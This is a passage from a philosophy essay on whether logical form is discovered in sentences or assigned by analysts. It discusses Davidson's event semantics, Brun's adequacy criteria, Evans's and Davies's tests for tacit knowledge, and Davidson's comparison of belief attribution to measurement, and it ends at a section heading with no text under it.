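The deepest uses Davidson's variables for events:

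∃e(Singing(e, a) ∧ Loud(e)) → ∃e Waking(e, b), ∃e(Singing(e, a) ∧ Loud(e)).

| Conclusion | Sentence letters | Predicates | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob woke | captured | captured | captured |
| Someone woke | missed | captured | captured |
| Ann sang | missed | missed | captured |
| Bob had been asleep | missed | missed | missed |

At the first depth, "Someone woke" needs a new letter, r, which has no connection with q. At the second depth, it becomes ∃x W(x), which follows from W(b). "Ann sang" still needs a new predicate, because L(x) treats singing loudly as a single unanalysed property. At the third depth, "Ann sang" follows when we drop Loud(e).

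Someone who only wants to know whether Bob woke doesn't need the longer formulas. The proof from sentence letters takes one step and doesn't assume that events exist. We can also derive "Ann sang" by keeping the predicates and adding the premise that whoever sings loudly sings, ∀x(L(x) → S(x)). This argument is valid too, so a logician has some choice about whether to put a fact into the form of a sentence or into an extra premise.

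"Bob had been asleep" follows from "Bob woke" as securely as any other inference in the table. We could capture it with a fourth formalization that represents waking as a change from being asleep to being awake. It isn't obvious whether this would belong to logic or to the study of the verb "wake".

### Two formulas for "Some boy sang"

Formulas can also differ without differing in depth. In classical logic these two are equivalent:

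∃x(Boy(x) ∧ Sang(x))

¬∀x(Boy(x) → ¬Sang(x)).

The first means that something is a boy and sang, and the second means that not every boy failed to sing. Both are true in the same situations, so they entail the same things.

The first formula looks more like the English sentence, which contains no "not", and this is the obvious reason to prefer it. A logician whose language has only "every" as a primitive quantifier may still use the second, to avoid adding a symbol. An intuitionist has a strong reason to choose the first, because in intuitionistic logic the second doesn't imply it. Refuting "every boy failed to sing" need not produce a boy who sang.

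The formula we assign to a sentence may also depend on the argument we want to check. Suppose we want to prove that "Some boy sang" follows from "It is not the case that every boy failed to sing". If we give both sentences the same formula, the proof is just "p, so p". Iacona imagines a student who uses one formula for "Not all Martians are green" and "Some Martians are not green". He thinks it would be unfair to mark this as a mistake, since the difference may not affect whether the student's argument is valid. That seems right if the two sentences are incidental to a longer argument, but not if the student is asked whether they are equivalent.

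These reasons mostly concern what the logician is doing, whereas the discovery view requires reasons that concern the speaker. For example, people generally take longer to evaluate sentences that contain a negation. If they evaluate "Some boy sang" without this delay, that is some evidence that speakers don't represent it with two negations. But a logician who only wants to test an argument can ignore this evidence, because it is about how people process the sentence.

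### What makes a formula adequate

Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, describes two tests for whether a formula is correct. The first compares truth conditions. If "Beth was amused, because Alf ate asparagus ice cream" is formalized as p ∧ q, the formula is wrong, because it is true and the sentence false when Alf ate the ice cream but Beth was amused by something else. The second test concerns the validity of arguments. If p ∧ q were correct, it would follow from "Beth was amused" and "Alf ate asparagus ice cream" that she was amused because he ate it, and that doesn't follow. Both tests require a key that records what each letter stands for.

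A formula can pass these tests and still be a bad formalization. "Alf is a bachelor" is true in the same circumstances as "Alf is a bachelor and Alf is not a carrot". If we formalize the first sentence as p ∧ ¬q, we can "prove" by logic alone that Alf is not a carrot, although the inference depends on what "bachelor" and "carrot" mean. Some logicians therefore also require the formula to resemble the grammar of the sentence, and others require a systematic procedure that builds it from formulas for the parts of the sentence. Since "Alf is a bachelor" has no part about carrots, either requirement would exclude p ∧ ¬q.

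A sentence may still have several acceptable formulas. "Jerry is faster than Tom" can be formalized as p; as F(a), where F(x) means "x is faster than Tom"; as G(b), where G(x) means "Jerry is faster than x"; or as H(a, b), where H(x, y) means "x is faster than y". Brun uses substitution to explain how such formulas are related. One formula refines another if we can get the first from the second by replacing simple symbols throughout with more complex expressions of the same kind. F(a) and G(b) don't refine each other, but H(a, b) refines both. In Ann's case we replace p with L(a), and then L(x) with ∃e(Singing(e, x) ∧ Loud(e)).

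In predicate logic, substitution never turns a valid argument into an invalid one. This is why "Bob woke" stays captured across the first row of the table, and why one valid formalization is enough to show that an argument is valid. Someone who objects that "Ann sang loudly, so Ann sang" is invalid when formalized with sentence letters has not analyzed the argument in enough detail.

The explanation works only if the adequate formulas for a sentence fit together. Brun requires that any two of them differ only in notation, or that one refines the other, or that a third adequate formula refines both. This rules out treating both formulas for "Some boy sang" as adequate. Whatever we substitute for the predicates, one formula begins with ∃ and the other with ¬, so no formula can refine both. Brun draws the same conclusion about two equivalent formulas for "Dogs bark and cats meow" that place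 the quantifiers differently. A formula can therefore be logically equivalent to an adequate one without being adequate itself.

Showing that an argument is invalid is harder than showing that it is valid, because an invalid formula may just be too coarse. We would have to rule out every finer analysis, including those nobody has thought of. Before Davidson, a logician could easily have believed that no analysis of "Tom beats up Jerry in the attic" goes deeper than a three-place predicate.

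Peregrin and Svoboda have four criteria for choosing among formulas, and the first two matter most. A formula should be reliable, meaning that it does not make clearly bad arguments valid, and ambitious, meaning that it makes valid as many as possible of the good arguments the logic is meant to cover. Among formulas that are equally good on both counts, they prefer one that resembles the sentence and uses few building blocks. Ambitiousness favours the event formula for Ann's singing, while Quine's maxim favours a formula with less structure. Brun points out that if we insisted on capturing every inference in the scope of the logic, we would have to reject most ordinary formalizations with sentence letters, even though they serve their purpose perfectly well.

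In practice, logicians apply the criteria by going back and forth between formulas and the inferences that people accept. Suppose we formalize "if" with →. This correctly makes "If it is raining, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off" valid. But A → B is true whenever A is false, so "It isn't raining; so if it is raining, the match will go ahead" also comes out valid, and most people would reject it. We can keep → and explain why the inference sounds wrong in some other way, for instance by pointing out that nobody would have a reason to say such a thing, or we can look for a different conditional. Mathematicians are content to keep →, while people who study everyday conversation often look for a different conditional. Peregrin and Svoboda compare the process to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method in ethics, in which we adjust principles and particular judgments until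 they agree.

This method doesn't show that forms are posited, since scientists also revise hypotheses in light of data and sometimes discard data in light of a hypothesis. Peregrin and Svoboda's position depends on their further claim that sentences of a natural language really do stand in relations of inference and incompatibility, though not perfectly definite ones, and that a formal language is a model of those relations. On their view, we need nothing behind the inferences, and certainly not a hidden structure of thought.

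They also mention Latin, which has no word for "the". "The boy sang" naturally becomes "Puer cantabat", for which the best formula seems to be ∃x(Boy(x) ∧ Sang(x)), without Russell's clause that there is only one boy. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks a formula gives the form of the thought, because if both sentences express the same thought, its form seems to depend on the language we start from. A defender of the discovery view can answer that the Latin sentence leaves more for the listener to work out from context, so the thought might be the same even though the sentences call for different formulas.

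### Form for semantics and form for logic

Iacona distinguishes two notions of logical form because of words like "this". Suppose someone points at the Earth in a picture and says "This is a planet", then points at the Moon and says "So this is a planet". The argument is invalid. But a theory of meaning explains how a sentence's meaning depends on its words and their arrangement, and these are the same both times. If we therefore represent both sentences as F(a), we get "F(a), so F(a)", which is valid. To explain why the argument is invalid, in logic we need "F(a), so F(b)".

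Words with different meanings may also need the same symbol in a logical formula. If one person says "I like ice cream" and another tells her "You don't like ice cream", they contradict each other. To show the contradiction, the two sentences must be formalized as F(a) and ¬F(a), with "a" standing for both "I" and "you". Iacona concludes that logic requires a form that depends on what a speaker says on a particular occasion, while semantics requires a form that belongs to the sentence however people use it.

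One could reply that "this" in the first example is really two words, this₁ and this₂, but Iacona thinks a similar reply would be unnatural for "I" and "you". Or one could exempt sentences that depend on context from formal explanation, but it would be hard to limit the exemption to sentences with words like "this". "All beers are cool" and "Not all beers are cool" contain no such word, yet they don't conflict if the speakers have different fridges in mind.

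Even if Iacona is right that a sentence has two logical forms, it doesn't follow that anyone assigns either of them. A word has both a spelling and a pronunciation without an analyst deciding either. Iacona thinks that the grammar and meaning of a sentence fix one form and that what the speaker said fixes the other. His argument counts against the idea that a sentence has only one logical form, but not against the view that logical form is discovered.

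Stich argues, more radically, that only logicians are entitled to the term "logical form". A linguist who studies meaning wants to predict which inferences speakers will judge to be good, setting aside lapses of memory and the like, while a logician wants to know which inferences are good. Suppose that most people accepted "All plumbers own vans; some van owners are rich; so some plumbers are rich". A theory of their judgments would have to account for this, but a logician should reject the inference, because the rich van owners may all be florists. Stich adds that logicians might one day find a system that serves science better, and would then change their account of entailment even though speakers' judgments had stayed the same.

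The linguist's theory also has to cover the whole language, whereas Stich's logician, like Quine's, is happy to use only part of it. So it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two projects produced the same structures.

This is a good reason not to equate what speakers judge with what logically follows. But Stich allows that linguists may posit "senses", which are theoretical entities in a psychological theory. Their structure helps to explain people's judgments. Someone who thinks that speakers' minds contain such structures can accept nearly everything Stich says and give the structures another name. His denial that linguists need logical form is therefore partly a dispute about whether to call these structures "logical".

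### Formalizing as commitment

Sagi agrees with Iacona that there are two notions, but thinks that the one for logic involves more than description. When we formalize an argument in order to evaluate it, we state the rules by which we are willing to have it judged. Some of these rules settle which expressions get the same symbol. Others restrict how we may interpret the symbols. We may stipulate, for example, that nothing is both red all over and green all over:

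I(allRed) ∩ I(allGreen) = ∅.

Here I(allRed) is the set of things that "red all over" applies to, and the rule is that this set shares no members with the set for "green all over". The inference "This is red all over, so it is not green all over" is valid with this rule, but not in standard predicate logic without it. Sagi argues that those who adopt the rule are bound by it and that others can hold them to it, but she doesn't claim that we ought to adopt it. People who have just laid down the rules of a formal language can't be wrong about them in the way that linguists can be wrong about the rules of English.

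Sagi disagrees with Iacona about how to formalize the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Both refer to Venus, although people once thought the evening star and the morning star were two different things. On Iacona's account, "Hesperus is a star, so Phosphorus is a star" has the form "F(a), so F(a)" and is valid, whether or not the speaker knows any astronomy. A competent speaker may therefore not know the logical form of her own sentences. Sagi thinks we should use one symbol for both names only if we are prepared to commit to their having the same reference. On her view, the person who formalizes an argument always has access to its logical form, because that person imposes it.

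Each account suits a different purpose. If we ask whether the premise could have been true and the conclusion false, the identity of the planet matters and the speaker's ignorance doesn't. If we ask whether she was justified in drawing the conclusion, her ignorance matters, and we would be wrong to credit her with an inference she couldn't have defended.

Interpretation also limits how freely we can make commitments. If an author uses "bank" first for a riverside and then for a business, we can commit to a single symbol for both, but we would be misreading the author. Sagi accepts that a formalization can be inadequate, but denies that this is ever because it fails to capture a pre-existing logical form. The misreading is still a factual mistake about what the author meant. So commitment explains why a formal rule binds those who adopt it, but formalization is still partly descriptive.

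### The argument against a single form

We can now state the main argument for the assignment view.

1. Many sentences have several adequate formalizations.
2. Which formalizations are adequate depends on the logical system and on the purpose of the analysis.
3. If a sentence had a logical form of its own, that form would make one formalization correct whatever the system and purpose.

So no formula gives *the* logical form of such a sentence, and it has a form only relative to someone's choice.

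Some of the variety in the first premise is harmless to the discovery view. Writing ∀y for ∀x throughout a formula, or switching to Polish notation, changes nothing of interest. A defender of the view can say that the logical form is what these versions have in common, which is roughly how Lepore and Ludwig proceed. The two classical formulas for "Some boy sang" differ in structure, but they can't both be adequate by Brun's standard. The remaining variety is among formulas that differ in depth.

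Differences in depth are a problem for the third premise. "Ann sang loudly" can be adequately formalized by both L(a) and the event formula, and both can be true of it, just as Ann can live both in France and in Lyon. Brun likewise says that coarse formulas represent less of a sentence's structure, but not a different structure. A sentence could therefore have its own form and several adequate formalizations.

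A defender of the assignment view may ask which of these formalizations is the sentence's logical form. Brun doubts that every sentence has a single finest formalization, so the natural answer, "the finest one", may not identify one form. For example, "Jerry is faster than Tom" could be formalized more finely as "there are two speeds such that Jerry can reach the first, Tom can reach the second, and the first is greater". Anyone who calls this semantic analysis rather than logic needs to explain why Davidson's introduction of events counts as logic.

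We might formalize "Red is a colour" as C(r), where r names red, or as ∀x(Red(x) → Coloured(x)), and neither formula refines the other. Brun's candidate for a formula that refines both treats red as one enormous scattered object with every red thing as a part. If only something so strange can reconcile the two, perhaps they are rival forms and we choose between them only for convenience. However, the second formula may be wrong. Frank Jackson argued in 1977 that it can't be what the sentence means, since everything red also has a shape and yet red is not a shape. The example is therefore unconvincing, because it needs both formulas to be clearly adequate and the second is not.

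The discovery view does not require a finest formula. There might be a series of finer and finer formulas, all true of the sentence. Defenders of the view would have to stop talking about *the* logical form, but they could still say that every formula in the series describes something the sentence has.

The second premise is true. In propositional logic "Ann sang loudly" can only be a sentence letter, while predicate logic can show more of its structure. But relativity to a logic doesn't make every formula acceptable. Once we have chosen predicate logic and said what the symbols stand for, we can't translate "some" as "every", and no purpose would make "and" an adequate substitute for "because" in the sentence about Beth. Purposes mostly determine how detailed an analysis should be. They seem to determine more than that for "if", since mathematicians and students of conversation choose different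 conditionals. But mathematicians who adopt → are deciding how to use "if" in proofs, and need not claim to describe how other people use it.

Peregrin and Svoboda can accept these replies. They never held that any formula will do, and they can say that only facts about which inferences are good constrain us. If two structures yield the same inferences, those facts can't favour either. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for assignment. A defender of the discovery view needs another kind of evidence to resist it, such as missing readings or differences in how people process sentences.

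The case is also mainly about sentences. Peregrin and Svoboda set aside arguments that nobody can put into a public language, because they think we couldn't study such arguments. A baboon that picks the right cup has no public language, and the observer who describes its choice doesn't decide whether it has a general operation for "or".

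## When a structure belongs to the thinker and not only to the theory

A baboon with a general operation for "or" may pick the same cups as one that only keeps track of likely hiding places. If the first has a logical structure that the second lacks, they must differ in something other than their choices. Philosophers have most carefully worked out what that difference might be in the case of language, where two sets of rules can give the same results for every sentence but divide the sentences up differently.

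### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark. In one, boys learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and in the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the two grammars allow the same sentences and that the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what all the boys say, because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. On Quine's definition, a rule guides people's behaviour only if they know the rule and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers of English, although both fit what they say.

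The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that native speakers follow rules they can't state, so one of two equivalent grammars can be right about them and the other wrong. Quine asks what would make this so. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which parts are the real ones wouldn't help, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves. Quine allows that the question may have an answer, but he wants someone to connect it with what speakers are disposed to do, beyond accepting some sentences and rejecting others. He suggests that the relevant dispositions might be to make certain transformations or inferences.

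He takes a harder line on logic. He calls the idea that logical analysis exposes a structure hidden in the sentence "both obscure and idle". His argument is much like Stich's about physicists' technical terms, and he adds that even a name can be treated in two ways. A logician can keep Fa as it is, which makes proofs quick, or rewrite it as ∃x(Fx ∧ x = a), which simplifies the laws of logic.

Chomsky replied that Quine had only described the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. The evidence in physics also fits more than one theory, but physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is right. They look for more evidence, and linguists can do the same. For example, we can divide "Ann saw Bob" after "Ann" or after "saw". In "Ann saw Bob, and Carl did so too", the words "did so" stand in for "saw Bob", which is some reason to treat "saw Bob" as a unit. English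 has no comparable phrase that stands in for "Ann saw".

Quine asked for this kind of evidence, so the two disagreed less than it seems. But the comparison with physics only works if the two grammars imply different things about speakers. We need to know how a speaker would differ if one grammar were true of her and an equivalent one were not, just as we know roughly how the world would differ if one theory of particles were true and its rival false.

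### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans answered this question for a language small enough to describe completely. It has ten names, including *a*, *b* and *c*, and ten predicates, including F, G and H. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy".

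A theory of meaning for this language has to state when each sentence is true. One way is to give every sentence an axiom of its own:

- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.

There are ninety-eight more of these. We can call the result the list theory. The word theory has only twenty-one axioms, ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them:

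- *a* refers to John.
- Something satisfies F if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence is true if and only if the thing its name refers to satisfies its predicate.

By the last axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the thing *a* refers to satisfies F. *a* refers to John, and John satisfies F if and only if he is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, as in the list theory. The two theories also agree about the other ninety-nine sentences, so nobody can choose between them by asking speakers when a sentence is true.

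Evans proposed that the axioms describe dispositions, and Wright (1986) sets out Evans's definition in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if and only if she has the following disposition. When she hears a sentence that combines *a* with any predicate she tacitly knows to apply to things with some property, she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has that property. Evans defined tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with the roles of name and predicate exchanged.

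This doesn't yet favour either theory, because the judgments are all about whole sentences. Evans therefore added that by a disposition he meant an underlying state that causes the judgments. On the list theory, a competent speaker has a hundred such states, one for each sentence. On the word theory, she has twenty. Two of them together cause her understanding of any given sentence, and each helps to cause her understanding of ten.

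### Learning, loss and revision

A speaker with one state per sentence and a speaker with one state per word would agree about all hundred sentences as long as their states stayed the same, but they would differ in how they learn, forget and change their minds.

| What happens | One state per sentence | One state per word |
|---|---|---|
| A learner who understands Fa, Fb and Ga hears Gb for the first time | doesn't understand it | understands it |
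| Damage destroys one state | loses one sentence | loses ten sentences |
| Damage destroys two states | loses two sentences | loses twenty, or nineteen if one state is for a name and the other for a predicate |
| A teacher explains that "Fa" is about Jim and not John | corrects one sentence | corrects all ten sentences with *a* |

Evans thought that a good theory of the brain would settle whether a structure belongs to the thinker, and that evidence about learning and loss would be a strong guide until we have one. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because we would use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which theory of the brain to accept.

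Martin Davies turned Evans's proposal into a general condition, known as the mirror constraint, that the causal structure of the speaker should mirror the derivational structure of the theory. If the theorist uses one axiom to derive the truth conditions of several sentences, then a single thing in the speaker should help cause her understanding of all of them. Heal (1994) describes the same requirement for tacit theories in general, saying that each proposition in the theory must correspond to a separate element inside the person, and that the causal relations among these elements must duplicate the logical relations among the propositions. The elements need not be inner sentences, so one can accept the constraint without accepting a language of thought.

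In the title of his 1987 paper, Davies asks whether a 5% difference can matter. The word theory has twenty-one axioms, and a third theory has twenty because it has no separate axiom for combining words. Instead, each of its predicate axioms also covers how the predicate combines with a name. The axiom for F, for example, is that a sentence with F and a name is true if and only if the thing the name refers to is bald. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Davies used revision to distinguish these two theories.

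Speakers might discover that every sentence in the language is about the past, so that "Fa" means that John *was* bald. A speaker with a separate state for combining words can update her understanding of all hundred sentences by changing that one state. A speaker who has the rule built into each of the ten predicates needs ten changes, and she might change F but forget G.

### Peacocke's level 1.5

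Christopher Peacocke explained in 1986 why a theory can be true of speakers who don't go through the theorist's proof line by line. The mirror constraint may seem to require that they do, which is hard to believe. The vision scientist David Marr had distinguished which function a system computes (level 1) from which algorithm it uses to compute it (level 2). Peacocke placed a level 1.5 between them, where we state what information the algorithm draws on.

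Speakers with a state for each sentence and speakers with a state for each word are alike at level 1, because they assign the same truth conditions. They differ at level 1.5, because only the second group draws on the information that *a* refers to John. Within the second group, one speaker might retrieve the name first, another the predicate, and a third both at once. These speakers use different algorithms, but the word-based theory is true of all of them.

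The distinction also helps with the matching-pairs formula, (a↔b)↔(c↔d). Suppose one network checks whether the first pair matches and then whether the second does, while another checks both at once. Both draw on the information in the formula, though their algorithms differ. A network that instead compares *a* with *c* draws on different information, even if it always gives the same answers.

Peacocke's claim is weaker than a claim about the algorithm and therefore easier to defend. But "draws on" is a causal notion, since a speaker may carry information she doesn't use. So level 1.5 specifies what kind of claim a theorist is making, and we still need something like the mirror constraint to test it.

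### A table that passes every behavioural test

A machine that looks up the hundred truth conditions in a table fits the word theory perfectly. It would fail the tests of learning and revision, but a machine with a larger table could pass them. The larger table would work like the machine Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation of a certain length.

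Suppose each of the ten names could refer to any of ten people and each of the ten predicates could stand for any of ten properties. That makes 10²⁰ possible languages. The machine has a table of a hundred truth conditions for each language, or 10²² entries in all, and a serial number in its memory determines which table it uses. Another table lists the number to switch to after each possible correction. If a teacher explains that "Fa" is about Jim, the machine switches numbers and then treats all ten sentences with *a* as being about Jim. With more tables for learners who know only some of the words, it would also pass the learning test, and nothing anyone said to it would distinguish it from a speaker who has a state for each word.

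If the engineer assigned the serial numbers at random, the machine still doesn't have the structure of the word theory. Destroying one entry removes one sentence from one language. Changing a digit of the serial number may change the meaning of any word, or of all twenty. No part of the machine affects all ten sentences with *a* and no others.

But the engineer could have given the serial number twenty digits, one for each word, with the first digit recording the person that *a* refers to. Changing that digit changes the ten sentences with *a* and no others. This machine satisfies the mirror constraint for names and predicates, although it still looks everything up in a table and behaves as before. So the question is whether a system contains a separate state that plays the role of each axiom, regardless of whether it uses a lookup table. We can only find out by changing its internal states,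 which is what interchange interventions do in neural networks.

The objection that no brain could hold 10²² entries is a good reason to think human speakers aren't machines of this kind, and it supports the hypothesis that they use the same states for many sentences. It doesn't help with the definition, because we need to know what such a machine would lack before we can use its size to argue that people are different.

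### A common cause of the wrong kind

Davies also described a system that seems to have the right common causes but lacks the structure of the word theory. As *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts the example, a speaker stores the truth conditions of the hundred sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, and two nutrients keep the cells working. We can imagine that each row holds the ten sentences with a particular name and has its own supply of one nutrient, while each column holds the ten sentences with a particular predicate and has its own supply of the other. If the supply to the first row fails, the speaker loses every sentence with the name *a* at once.

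The pattern of loss is what we would expect from a speaker with a state for each word. Each group of ten sentences even has a common cause, the nutrient that keeps its row of cells working. But the nutrient would keep those cells working whatever they contained, even if each were about a different person instead of John. Davies concluded that the causal structure must be sensitive to the information in the cells, which is why revision matters. If the speaker learns that "Fa" is about Jim, she changes one cell, and the nutrient doesn't change the other nine.

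A stroke can cut off blood to a whole region of the brain, so a patient may lose two abilities together because they depend on neighbouring tissue. Losing two abilities together is therefore weaker evidence that they share a structure than revising them together.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there couldn't be an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision. There could be if we add a device that detects when someone changes a cell and copies the change along the row. When the speaker learns that "Fa" is about Jim, the device replaces John with Jim in the other nine cells. She then passes the revision test, although she still reads only a single cell each time she hears a sentence.

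The constraint is still useful, but whether the structure is the speaker's own depends on which process we are asking about. The copying device treats the ten sentences as having a common subject, so the process she uses to *revise* her understanding has some of the structure of the word theory. But when she *understands* a sentence, the process has the structure of the list theory, which we could confirm by changing a cell while the device is switched off.

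### Wright's objections

Some of Wright's objections would apply even if the evidence about learning and loss favoured the word theory. The most serious is that Evans gave no reason to use axioms about meaning. We could keep the list theory and add a hypothesis about the brain, for example that a single state helps to cause the understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the same evidence without mentioning reference.

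*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's answer that a theory which has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether a state in the speaker is about John. The nutrient example provides a better answer. The nutrient supply is a single state that helps the speaker understand every sentence with *a*, so Wright's added hypothesis is true of her too. To exclude her, Wright would have to add that the state determines whom the ten sentences are about, and that they will all be about Jim if it changes in a certain way. The addition then amounts to the axiom for *a*, read as a claim about the speaker.

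Wright also points out that the word theory has twenty-one axioms but Evans gives the speaker only twenty states. Someone with Evans's dispositions for names and predicates already understands what it means to combine them, so the axiom for combining words describes nothing further in her. This criticism of Evans is fair, but Davies's revision test gives the axiom something to describe. A speaker who can change in a single step how all her words combine has something that Evans's twenty states leave out. If she can't do this, the theory with twenty axioms describes her better.

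Another complaint is that the definitions are circular. Evans explains what it is to know a name by mentioning knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright accepts that we understand words in this interdependent way, but he thinks that someone who describes a disposition should be able to say independently what triggers it. We can avoid the circle by describing all twenty states together. Ten are of one kind and ten of another, and any state of the first kind and any of the second jointly cause the right judgment about one sentence. This description doesn't mention knowing a name or a predicate.

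Wright's last point is that philosophers use a strange method to write theories of meaning if Evans is right about what those theories describe. They mostly take their categories from Frege and have collected no data about how people learn or lose a language. Wright suggests that we think of the theory as more like a computer program. To explain how pigeons find their way home, we might first write a program, without doing experiments, that would get a device home from what a pigeon can sense. Then we would investigate whether pigeons embody the program, which they could do without having a separate state for each line.

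This account describes philosophers' practice better than Evans's does, but it leaves the original question open. Two programs can send the pigeon in the same direction every time, just as two grammars can allow the same sentences. We would need a condition much like Davies's to say which program the bird embodies. Wright himself says that the notion of embodying information urgently needs clarification.

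### Whether it is knowledge

Evans didn't think tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous might avoid it, keep it away from her family, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state that corresponds to the axiom for *a*, by contrast, only helps her understand sentences with *a* in them. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that such a state isn't knowledge of any kind, because it isn't connected to the speaker's reasons.

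That conclusion seems right, and it is compatible with the discovery view, because a structure can be a fact about a speaker without her knowing about it, as the structure of her lungs is. But it limits what the discovery view can establish. Sagi wanted people to have access to the logical form of their own arguments because they are answerable for it. A speaker may never have thought about a structure that passes Davies's test, and may not recognise it in a formula, so the structure can explain why she draws an inference without showing that she was justified.

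### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies denied that neural networks with overlapping encodings could have tacit knowledge. He thought tacit knowledge requires inputs with a common meaning to share a physical property that sends them all to the same mechanism. In these networks, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns don't all share a property, nothing guarantees that the network treats them alike.

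Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that requiring related inputs to share an identical property is too strict for large language models. These models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Budding suggests that this similarity can serve in place of an identical property by leading the model to process related inputs in the same way. But a network can also process two similar lists differently, so the argument depends on evidence from interventions.

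Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model then gave answers that fitted the new location, even when the prompts were worded differently. If the model had memorised a separate answer to each prompt, changing one answer should have left the others unchanged.

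Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Another reason for caution is that the researchers wrote a new association into the network, which might override many routes that had nothing in common before the edit. It would be more convincing to change a state the network already uses and show that its answers about the Eiffel Tower change as predicted while its other answers stay the same.

### From words to inferences

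Evans's language has no "and", "or" or "if", but the same tests apply to logical structure. On Davidson's analysis, people infer "Brutus stabbed Caesar" from "Brutus stabbed Caesar violently" by dropping part of a conjunction. If speakers really do this, the state behind the inference should also be involved when they infer "Ann sang" from "Ann sang and Bob danced". A patient who loses the ability to make one inference should tend to lose the other, and if we could interfere with that state directly, both should change.

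The sceptic who attributes the inference to the meanings of adverbs predicts something different. If each adverb has its own rule, people should be able to lose the adverb inferences one at a time. If one rule covers them all, people may lose these inferences together but should still manage the inference with "and". Quine asked for a disposition that would distinguish two equivalent sets of rules, and these predictions describe one for a logical form.

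## Whether an assigned structure can still be objective

A theorist who predicts which inferences a patient will lose together is looking for a structure inside the patient. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Robert Stalnaker thought that we can say true things about people's thoughts without finding such a structure. On their views, the analyst chooses the sentences or possibilities that describe a thought, and facts about the thinker determine whether the description is correct.

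### Sentences as a measuring scale

This position is modelled on measurement. A stick has no number inside it, but the claim that it is two metres long can still be true or false. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, holds that we use sentences to keep track of beliefs as we use numbers to keep track of lengths. When we say that Ann believes it is raining, the sentence "it is raining" is ours, and Ann need not have an object before her mind to have the belief.

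Some relations among the numbers match relations among the things we measure, while others come only from the scale. Suppose we take the temperature of some water three times.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 10 | 50 |
| Second reading | 20 | 68 |
| Third reading | 40 | 104 |
| Second reading ÷ first reading | 2 | 1.36 |
| Second rise ÷ first rise | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 | 36 ÷ 18 = 2 |

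To get Fahrenheit from Celsius, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The 32 cancels when we subtract one reading from another, and the 1.8 cancels when we divide one difference by another. So the second rise was twice the first on both scales, but "the water became twice as hot" is true on one scale and false on the other.

Davidson wanted a theory of this kind for minds. His evidence is which of two sentences a person would rather have true, which an observer can learn without knowing what either sentence means. The theory draws on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is a quarter, and that rain is worth 2 to her and a dry day 10. She learns nothing from the tautology "It will rain or it won't", so its value to her is the average of those two values weighted by probability, ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 10 = 8. A weighted average can't be lower than both values or higher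 than both, so a rational person can't prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or a tautology to both.

If an observer who doesn't know Ann's language finds a way of changing sentences that fits this pattern in her preferences, the observer has a reason to translate it as "not". Davidson thinks the observer can identify "and" and "if and only if" the same way, then work out how probable Ann considers each sentence, and finally what her sentences mean. So although the observer supplies the sentences that describe Ann, her preferences determine which of her expressions count as logical words.

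Robert Matthews used the analogy against the language of thought. In *The measure of mind*, Matthews (1994) discusses how the analogy threatens the usual view that a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition. His later book of the same name argues that theory and experiment give little support to the claim that believing something requires an explicit inner representation with its own role in causing behaviour.

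### What survives a change of scale

If sentences are like numbers, we can ask which features of a formula would stay the same if we indexed the same thoughts differently. Suppose one observer says Ann believes (a↔b)↔(c↔d), and another says she believes (a↔c)↔(b↔d). These formulas are equivalent, so the same conclusions follow from both. If Ann also learns that a↔b, for example, she can infer c↔d on either description. But only the first formula contains a↔b as a part. Changing the formula preserves its inferential relations but not its constituents, which suggests that the constituents belong to the scale, like the ratio of 2 between the first two Celsius readings.

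However, this follows only if inferential relations are all that a description of Ann has to preserve. Ratios of temperatures also seemed to be artefacts until physicists concluded that there is a lowest possible temperature. The Kelvin scale starts from that point, so its ratios are meaningful, and the water at the second reading was only about 3.5% hotter than at the first. Evidence of the kind that Evans and Davies wanted could similarly show that constituents aren't artefacts. If damage to Ann's ability to compare *a* with *b* disrupts her answers to the whole problem, but damage to her ability to compare *a* with *c* doesn't, only the first formula preserves that fact. The measurement analogy therefore doesn't show that constituents are artefacts, because that depends on which facts about the thinker a description should preserve.

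Davidson himself allows that some structure is more than a convenience for the analyst. He considers a language with names, predicates and words like "and", but no quantifiers. We can state the truth conditions of each simple sentence as a whole, as Evans's list theory did, and use truth tables for the compound sentences. Davidson sees no compelling reason to think that someone with only this language has a concept of an object. Pronouns and quantifiers change that, because "somebody sang and then he left" is true only if the same person did both. Davidson thinks that an interpreter must then match names and predicates with objects.

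### Patterns with different error rates

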